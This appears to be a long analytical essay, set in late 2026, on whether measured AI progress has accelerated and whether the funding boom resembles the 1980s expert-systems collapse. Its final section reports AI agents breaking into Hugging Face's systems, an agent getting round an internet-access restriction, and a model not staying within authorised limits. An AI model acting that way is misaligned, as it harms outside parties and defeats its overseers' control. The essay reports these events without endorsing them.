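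Names can encourage the mistake. In 1976 Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested "G0034" instead, so that they would have to show that the program understood anything. Mitchell applies his point to benchmarks. When programs beat people on tests with "reading comprehension" in their names, headlines said computers were becoming better readers than humans, although some programs had only found statistical shortcuts to the answers. The other two fallacies she describes are that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, which Moravec had also criticised, and that intelligence does not depend on having a body.

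One test of a supposed first step is whether the same approach later succeeds at other tasks. Deep Blue's approach did not go much beyond chess. GPT-3 did much better by this test, since later language models with the same basic design write software and prove theorems. Mitchell's warning therefore holds up as a caution about evidence, but GPT-3 now looks like a poor example. Speaking of "intelligence" as one quantity is also a problem. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if there is a single scale for ranking intelligences. A claim about a particular task does not need that assumption.

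### Breaks that remain

The best evidence that some jumps were real comes from the ImageNet contest. The winner's error rate fell by 9 percent of its previous value in 2011 and by 36 percent in 2012. It then fell by an average of 36 percent a year to 2014, and by 47 percent in 2015. These are proportional changes, so the choice of axis cannot explain the difference. The organisers chose the task in advance, so nobody selected it for its fast progress. The 2012 jump also came well before programs did as well as a trained person. The main weakness of this evidence is that the contest began in 2010, so there is only one earlier annual change to compare with 2012.

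Speech recognition is another example, with rapid improvement following an apparent plateau. Grace's survey, which ended in 2013, found steeply diminishing gains in accuracy across much of machine learning. It cites the speech researcher Roger Moore, who thought error rates for conversational speech were levelling off at between 20 and 50 percent. By 2017, IBM and Microsoft were reporting error rates of 5 to 6 percent on a standard set of recorded telephone calls, though these were easier to transcribe than much everyday conversation.

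Go programs also improved quickly after they had passed the best humans, when beating a champion could no longer make steady progress look sudden. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, five months earlier. That result implies a difference of about 360 Elo points. The gain against other opponents may be smaller, since both programs came from the same laboratory and used similar methods.

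ARC-AGI-3 is harder to interpret. The best score with the Standard harness rose from 0.5 percent to 62.7 percent in about six months. Scores between 0 and 100 percent often rise fastest in the middle, as in the chess example. If the scores followed the Elo formula, which is only an analogy, the rise would equal about 1,000 points, or 20 years of progress at the rate of chess programs. Passing a human level is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, though practice on similar puzzles may explain some. The result is evidence of very fast progress but not of acceleration, because the test is too new to have an earlier rate to compare it with.

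## Whether measured progress has accelerated

To show that progress has accelerated, researchers need two rates of improvement on the same measure, and the later rate must be higher by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. They should also choose the measure before they know the results, because if they check 40 benchmarks and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to speed up by luck, about two will. Most AI benchmarks are too new, or saturate too soon, to provide both rates.

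### Large jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts studied how often technologies jump ahead of their trends, to judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 100 and had been rising by 2 a year. If the next year's record is 300 instead of 102, the extra 198 equals 99 years of progress. If the record had been growing by 2 percent a year, the same jump equals only about 54 years. The group called a jump robust if it did not depend heavily on choices such as whether to treat the earlier trend as linear or exponential.

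AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that were robust jumps of more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and another 53 that were smaller or less robust. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power for their weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph, measured by how fast a message could cross the ocean. None of the ten was in AI. The 2008 jump in chess ratings equaled about four years of progress at the previous rate. So did AlexNet's win in the ImageNet contest, though that estimate is based on only one earlier change in the error rate.

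Large jumps are probably rarer than these numbers suggest, since AI Impacts mostly examined cases that someone had proposed as likely jumps. Progress can also return to its old rate after a jump, as it did in chess, so a jump is different from an acceleration.

### One score from many benchmarks

Benchmarks for language models tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test covers a long enough period. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining nearly 40 of them, as Epoch AI explained when it launched the index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the benchmark's difficulty b:

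score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is a number for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores.

This method can compare models that have no benchmark in common if other models connect them. Suppose a is 1, and an old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark while a newer one scores 88 percent. The formula puts the newer model 2 units higher. If the newer model scores 12 percent on a hard benchmark and the latest model scores 50 percent, the latest is 2 units above the newer model and 4 above the old one. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

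Using data to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year compared with 8. A later Epoch estimate, using data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The faster rate has therefore lasted, but it has not risen again across the industry.

Epoch's table of scores for individual models gives a less tidy picture:

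| Period | Best model at start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | GLaM (109.0) to GPT-4 (125.8) | 13 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo (127.3) | 1 |
| April to December 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo to o1 (142.3) | 22 |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | o1 to Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 13 |

The first two periods together average just under 8 points a year, in line with Epoch's figure. But that average combines fast growth up to GPT-4 with a year in which the best score barely moved. The rate after o1 was about the same as before GPT-4, so part of the acceleration in 2024 was a return to the earlier rate.

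The early scores are also very uncertain. GLaM's score could be anywhere from 89 to 116, so the first rate could be anywhere from 29 points a year down to 8, even if GPT-4's score were exact. Epoch advises caution about scores from before 2023.

### Checking the break in 2024

Epoch AI chose April 2024 by searching for the date that best divided the data into a slower and a faster period. Such a search will find some change of slope even in data that only fluctuate around a straight line, so the size of the change is easy to overstate. Epoch AI also notes that its test assumes a single sudden break, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

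Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a harder test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, to the data up to a certain date and measured how well each predicted the following six months. They then added the next result and repeated this. A curve that merely fits past fluctuations should predict poorly. They also checked whether leaving out individual results changed the curves' ranking.

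The test covered four measures. On three of them (the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests), a single straight line predicted worse than curves that allowed for faster growth. The best predictions came from one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but does not determine its exact rate.

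The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In this benchmark a model gets five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem and cannot use outside tools. Developers had not concentrated on that kind of work, which may explain the difference. An acceleration may also have occurred but gone undetected, because only about a year of data predates reasoning models.

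The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming. Models can practise these much as game programs practise games, because a computer can check their answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without this advantage. The evidence for an acceleration around 2024 is good for mathematics and programming, but the study gives little reason to assume one elsewhere.

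Another criticism of the index is that the distance between two scores depends on the assumptions of the model that produces them. *General capability* compares the index to IQ for this reason. The step from 120 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 140 to 150. A different formula could compress the upper end of the scale, and the acceleration would then shrink or disappear. This is less of a problem for a measure with a natural unit, such as hours of work.

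### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how its researchers combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software chores that take between one and 30 seconds to research problems designed for a full working day. Skilled people attempt the tasks and METR records their times. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as the human time t increases:

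chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person five hours. It does not mean that the model works for five hours or can replace a person for that long.

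Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the first version of the test but an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a slope, β, of about 0.6. On this curve, Opus 4.5 would succeed at about 71 percent of one-hour tasks and 30 percent of 20-hour tasks. Because its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, the point where the curve crosses 50 percent is hard to locate.

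In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version with more long tasks. It raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes. METR's table gives these horizons:

| Model | Release date | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 minutes |
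| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 minutes |

The doubling time between two models is the number of days between them divided by log₂ of the ratio of their horizons. GPT-5 came 877 days after GPT-4 and had a horizon 61 times as long, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days. The same calculation gives 89 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 and 188 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. The choice of models can therefore make progress appear to have sped up, from 148 days per doubling to 89, or slowed down, from 89 to 188.

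Comparing pairs of models gives such different answers because each horizon is uncertain. The range for Opus 4.5 on the first version of the test extended beyond 20 hours, though METR thought the upper end was probably noise. If its true horizon had been 20 hours, the last doubling time would be 44 days instead of 188. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 and GPT-5 scored 150, so that index showed no progress between them.

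METR's own estimates are more reliable because they come from a line fitted to many models. The horizon doubled every 196 days in all the data since 2019 (growth of about 3.6 times a year), every 131 days since 2023 (7 times) and every 89 days since 2024 (17 times). The periods overlap, so all three estimates include the data from 2024 onwards. Epoch, which looked for a single break in METR's data, also found that progress accelerated, but growth was only 40 percent faster from October 2024.

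METR corrected its model in March 2026, which reduced the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent. If GPT-5's horizon had fallen by the full 20 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had stayed the same, the doubling time between them would have been 108 days instead of 89. With the correction, the recent trend is somewhat slower, but still faster than before 2024.

Since then the measure has nearly run out of difficult tasks. The next notable model, Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found this slightly above METR's trend but within the margin of error. In May METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Time horizons are therefore good evidence for an acceleration around 2024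 but cannot show whether there was another in 2026.

### When a benchmark runs out

Models saturated Epoch's FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, even faster. The problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, are meant to resemble research. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

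The two scores come from different versions of the problem set. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. A correct solution gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so the corrections probably explain part of the rise, but they cannot explain most of it. Even if 42 percent of the Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a model able to solve nearly every problem would have scored well over 5 percent. Progress was clearly very fast, but Tier 4 lasted only 14 months, and as with ARC-AGI-3, there was no earlier rate to compare it with.

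SWE-bench Verified has a longer record but worse flaws. Its 500 problems are reported faults in real Python projects, and a model's fix counts as correct if the changed code passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every fault but had not seen the tests might not score much above 84 percent.

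OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original programmer's solution can pass even a flawed test. Models may still be improving when scores level off just below 84 percent, and any rise above that level may reflect only more memorization. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch's index is less vulnerable because a flaw in one benchmark affects only part of the score, but the whole index will rise too fast if training exposes models to many benchmarks.

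### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems do a large share of the work of improving AI, each generation could arrive sooner than the one before. Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI has begun to do this work. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. People had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

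Writing code faster speeds up research by a smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineering is 1.6 times as fast, overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. A simplified calculation gives a similar result. Suppose engineering takes 50 of every 100 hours of research. At 1.6 times the speed, it takes about 31 hours, so the same research takes 81 hours and goes 1.23 times as fast. If research on algorithms provides 70 percent of progress, and more computing power and data provide the rest at an unchanged rate, overall progress is 0.7 × 1.23 + 0.3, or 1.16 times as fast.

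Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a higher figure for individual researchers. He used Anthropic's report that its staff were adopting eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate depends heavily on the assumption about the new code, and coding agents may write more code than necessary.

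Staff estimates of their own productivity do not resolve the question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and an experiment it ran in early 2025 supports that caution. Experienced programmers used AI on some tasks and not on others, and they thought AI had made them faster, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with it. METR (2026) believes that AI now does speed programmers up, but its attempt to repeat the experiment gave only very weak evidence about how much, because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably measure time for people running several agents at once.

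### The 2026 measurements at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is the measured pace of improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for acceleration. To meet it, models must gain as much in one year as they would have gained in two at the earlier pace, and AI's contribution to research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two.

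METR, which saw the unpublished version of Anthropic's Risk Report, thought the public version understated the acceleration. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the unpublished version put its central estimate of the acceleration just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

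That review was part of a larger study, for which METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That period falls almost entirely after the 2024 break in Epoch's index, so this would be a second acceleration. On Anthropic's version of the index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

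This interval excludes constant growth, but it reflects only one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less closely tailored to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic may also have been catching up, since in early October 2025 its best model scored 146.4 on Epoch's index and OpenAI's best scored 150.3.

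The result depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump rather than a lasting change in pace. He accepts METR's conclusion because the unreleased models continue the faster trend. The index also measures mainly tasks whose answers are easy to check, which is one of the reasons METR thinks it might exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

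The cause is less certain than the change of pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but that other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the earlier one, that estimate implies it would be about 1.2 times without AI's help. Readers cannot check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes him as saying that publishing the details risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster."

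On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore a forecast, and Anthropic has not published enough for others to judge it. In September, the critic Ramez Naam had argued that an "intelligence explosion" was not visible in the data, and he read OpenAI's results on tasks from its own research as flat. METR's later findings weaken his argument about Anthropic, but they do not cover OpenAI.

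Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, the acceleration may not continue by itself. Suppose people improve a model by 10 units, the better model speeds up research enough to add 5 more, and those 5 lead to another 2.5. If the additions keep halving, the total approaches 20 units. AI has then doubled progress, but further progress needs more human effort. If each improvement instead led to a larger one, 10 units would produce 12, then 14.4, and so on until something else ran short, such as computing power for experiments.

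METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and is not confident about this. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing what to work on. That gap could make each round of improvement smaller than the last. METR's comparison covers only about a year at the faster pace, too short to show whether the rounds are shrinking or growing.

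## Whether the causes of the 1980s collapse are present now

Rapid progress does not guarantee that investors will keep funding it. People use "AI winter" for both a fall in funding and a stall in capability, and either can happen without the other. Speech recognition improved greatly in the 1990s, while AI was short of money and attention. Between March 2023 and April 2024, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index barely rose, although investors were putting huge sums into AI startups. In the long run each event tends to cause the other, because research needs money and investors need results, but this can take years. At the end of 2026, funding looks much more at risk than capability.

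### Who pays for the boom

By 1985 American companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on expert systems, according to Kahn (2025) in *Is an ‘AI winter’ coming?*. In January 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend at least $640 billion that year on capital projects, largely data centres and chips. By October they had raised the total to $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. American consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so the 1985 figure is worth about $3 billion today, and the 2026 figure is more than 200 times as large.

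But the 1985 figure is what customers spent on AI, while the 2026 figure is what four suppliers spend on equipment, some of it for other purposes. A closer match is the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which was about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would take in about $108 billion a year, or about 35 times the 1985 figure after inflation. This total includes consumer subscriptions and leaves out all other developers.

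The money now comes mainly from companies rather than governments. A few sponsors still provide much of it, but these sponsors have large incomes of their own. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle to the four and reports that the five spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Together they could have paid for about 86 percent of this spending without borrowing or using reserves, though only Microsoft's operations generated enough to cover all of its own.

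Smaller companies are more exposed. CoreWeave borrows to build data centres and rents out the computing capacity. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18 percent in November. A yield that high means lenders see a serious risk of default.

Suppliers have also begun to finance their customers. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, according to a note by the broker JM Financial summarised in NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026). If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia could lose a major customer and have to cover its leases. JM Financial compares this with the telecoms bust of 1999–2001, which is a better parallel than anything in the expert-systems boom.

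### What the leading developers sell

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The 2026 figures are probably unaudited, because American rules require an audit of the full-year figures in a prospectus but not of the months since. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 came from a rise in the value of notes that holders can convert into shares. Its operating loss, which better reflects how the business is doing, was $567 million in the third quarter.

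OpenAI is still a private company, and its figures come from documents it showed to investors. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion, more than the company's revenue. Including share-based pay, the loss was about $13.5 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

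Annualised revenue, which scales a short period's sales up to a full year, is even less reliable. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. The Russian site iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) says the company told investors it was about $50 billion. If quarterly revenue of $10 billion was growing at a steady 50 percent a quarter, September's annualised revenue would have been about $45 billion, so the lower figure is more plausible. Anthropic also looks larger by comparison because it counts sales through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

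OpenAI says that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and that nearly 100 million of its users pay. No AI product of the 1980s had a mass market. Adoption by large companies differs less between the two periods. Kahn writes that nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, said they had deployed expert systems at the height of that boom. Anthropic says that more than half of the Fortune 500 each bring it at least $100,000 a year. Expert systems collapsed despite widespread adoption, so adoption alone would not protect language models from a similar collapse.

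Repeat spending is stronger evidence. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports "net revenue retention" of about 900 percent, which means that for every $1 million customers spent a year earlier, the same customers now spend about $9 million. Customers don't usually increase their spending that much on a product they find useless. But five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so decisions by a few customers could substantially change its revenue.

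### Whether customers profit

In Census Bureau surveys, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. That month the consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings had stayed at 37 percent.

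The benefit could have grown even though the share stayed flat, because McKinsey's figure would not change if the same 37% of firms gained twice as much as the year before. The flat share does suggest that a year of much better models brought few additional firms their first measurable gain. Apollo Global's chief economist goes further and sees "zero financial payoff" outside the technology industry (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says*, 2026).

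Disappointing returns for customers are the cause of the 1980s collapse that is easiest to recognise today, but buyers have stayed patient so far. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget. The survey came before the autumn fall in share prices, and executives who run AI projects have reasons to defend them.

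### Hardware, upkeep and promises

Lisp machines failed because ordinary workstations became good enough to replace them. Kahn suggests that today's data centres could be replaced in the same way by smaller models, some of which need far less computing power and may not even need Nvidia's chips. Investors take this possibility seriously. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that AI shares fell in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a cheaper model, Kimi K3. But cheaper computing can lead people to use more of it, and the big cloud companies' sales are still growing quickly. If the data centres turned out to be unnecessary, their owners would lose a lot of money, but the models would work as well as before.

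Upkeep has changed more. DEC needed dozens of staff to keep the rules in its expert systems up to date. A language model can often use new information if someone simply gives it the relevant document. The main expense is computing power instead. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of 2026. From these figures, one can calculate:

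| First nine months | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue | Cost as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $4.4 billion | About $2.6 billion | About 170% |
| 2026 | About $18.8 billion | $33.2 billion | About 57% |

Anthropic's costs are growing much more slowly than its sales, but it has also committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments will be spread over a long period, but the danger is that they would be hard to reduce quickly if growth stopped.

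AI leaders still attach dates to their promises, as researchers did before the earlier collapses. Kahn cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said that human-level AI could arrive in 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that agents might "materially change the output of companies" in 2025. In Hong's trial, no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so Amodei's date looks too early. Financial promises may matter more, because investors can check them with little argument about what "human-level" means. According to Exame, OpenAI has told investors to expect $35 billion in revenue in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027.

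### Senator's comparison with expert systems

Ted Senator, an independent consultant, makes the most detailed comparison of the two booms in *Implications for AI Research*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Senator (2026) treats expert systems and language models as ways of capturing knowledge. People could inspect an expert system's rules. A language model extracts far more knowledge from text on the internet, but nobody has checked that knowledge for accuracy, and it is hard to examine inside the model.

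He measured researchers' enthusiasm by counting the titles of AAAI papers:

| Conference | Words in title | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | "Expert" or "Expert System" | 8 |
| 1982 | "Expert" or "Expert System" | 9 |
| 2022 | "Large Language Model" or "LLM" | 1 |
| 2023 | "Large Language Model" or "LLM" | 2 |
| 2024 | "Large Language Model" or "LLM" | 72 |
| 2025 | "Large Language Model" or "LLM" | 264 |

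Senator does not divide these counts by the total number of papers, and the early conferences were much smaller, so comparing 264 with 9 exaggerates the difference between the booms. But the rise from 2 to 264 in two years is too steep for conference growth to explain.

His counts were different for a sister conference, which at first accepted only applications already in use. "Expert" appeared in 8 of 21 titles in 1991, 1 of 19 in 1992, and 5 of 16 in both 1993 and 1994. Companies were evidently still deploying expert systems after investors had lost interest. Many of the techniques later became ordinary features of other software, such as the rule processing in Oracle's databases.

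Senator adds a cause of disappointment that most histories overlook. Expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for example, is a small part of a doctor's work. If it took 10 percent of the doctor's time, a perfect diagnosis program could save at most that 10 percent. The companies selling empty "shells", which were expert systems without the knowledge filled in, also failed because customers wanted finished systems for their own industry, and supplying the knowledge was the expensive part. Language models are less vulnerable to both problems, since one model can help with many parts of a job and already contains a lot of knowledge. They still have to work with a company's databases and procedures, which may explain why so few firms report higher earnings.

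He describes three ways a boom can end:

- **Disillusionment** follows when expectations were unrealistic. Funding dries up, companies close their pilot projects, and researchers avoid the name "AI". He thinks expert systems ended this way.
- **Realism** means that the bubble deflates slowly. People learn what the technology can and cannot do, and it becomes one component of larger systems.
- **Explosion** means that the boom was justified and the technology transforms the world, as the internet did.

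Senator expects the enthusiasm to wane. He considers a slow deflation by far the most likely outcome, though he admits he also hopes for it and does not rule out an explosion. His paper deliberately does not address how good language models will become, but the comparison depends on this. Expert systems disappointed people because their limits persisted. Since Senator wrote the paper, apparently in late 2025, language models have improved rapidly and customers have bought far more of them. Both facts make disillusionment with the technology less likely than it was in 1987.

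They do not rule out a financial crash. The internet had one around 2000 and still transformed the world, so Senator's endings can overlap. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes a "profitability bust", in which a technology works but investors cannot capture enough of the gains. Suppose a model saves a customer $100. A company with no competitors might charge $80 for it, but competition among five companies with equally good models might push the price down to $20, leaving most of the benefit to customers. EconoFact also cites the American railway companies that borrowed heavily and went bankrupt in the panic of 1873, although railways eventually brought large economic returns.

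### The 2025 warnings and the 2026 share-price fall

Talk of a new AI winter spread in the late summer of 2025. Kahn listed reasons for it, including high share prices, studies that cast doubt on whether models really reason, and an MIT study that found that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots were failing. He left open whether a winter would follow. A month later, Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, described a "cold snap" and quoted consultants who expected it to pass, including Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG, who called the moment "early spring".

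| Concern in 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI shares cost too much | American chip shares have fallen about 40 percent from their 2026 peak |
| Investment could dry up | The four largest spenders invested 84 percent more in the third quarter than a year earlier |
| Models might not really reason | Performance on mathematics and programming has risen sharply |
| Companies could lose patience | Budgets are growing, but few additional firms report higher earnings |
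| Small models could make data centres unnecessary | No sign of this in cloud sales |

The warnings about share prices seem to have held up best, but prices reached new records before falling more than a year later. The Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, peaked in early October 2026. In November it briefly fell 20 percent below that record and ended the month about 17 percent down, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). Anthropic sold its first public shares in November at $83, above the $70–78 range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Within about a week they were trading below $75.

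Doubts about AI were only part of the reason for the sell-off. Inflation was 3.8 percent, the US government had announced new tariffs, and interest rates were rising. An analyst quoted in The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) thought higher rates were the real problem, because they undermined confidence in the borrowing behind the boom. JM Financial noted that profits were holding up, with Nvidia's revenue doubling to $115.8 billion.

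Investors have become more selective but are still funding AI companies. Exame reports that Anthropic's share sale raised more than $100 billion. OpenAI had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* cites a mid-November CNBC report that OpenAI had raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, but on 1 December the Financial Times still described a round of up to $20 billion as incomplete. The $1.25 trillion valuation was still 47 percent above the one in March.

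People still disagree about what the fall means. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, says it confirms his warnings since 2023 that price wars would make profits hard to achieve. He is largely right about OpenAI, but Anthropic's small operating loss weakens his argument. Cahn (2026), in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, thinks investors are rightly abandoning an unsustainable building boom just as the technology starts to deliver results. Cahn invests in young AI companies, and outsiders cannot easily check his claim because it relies partly on private demonstrations.

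Spending plans for 2027 will be a better test than share prices. In a Bank of America survey cited by Stringham (2026) in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, 52 percent of fund managers thought that one or more of the biggest suppliers of AI infrastructure would say within half a year that they were cutting their spending. JM Financial instead projects that the four largest will increase spending by 28 percent, to about $935 billion. The four companies are due to give their first forecasts in late January.

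### Pauses for safety

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it stopped training its most capable models after an agent got round a restriction on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

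None of this was a winter in either sense. OpenAI's revenue grew by about half in the quarter that included the first pauses, and investors were still offering it money. Capability had not stalled either. The companies paused because their models could do dangerous things, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. DARPA, by contrast, cut its projects in the 1980s because the systems could do too little.

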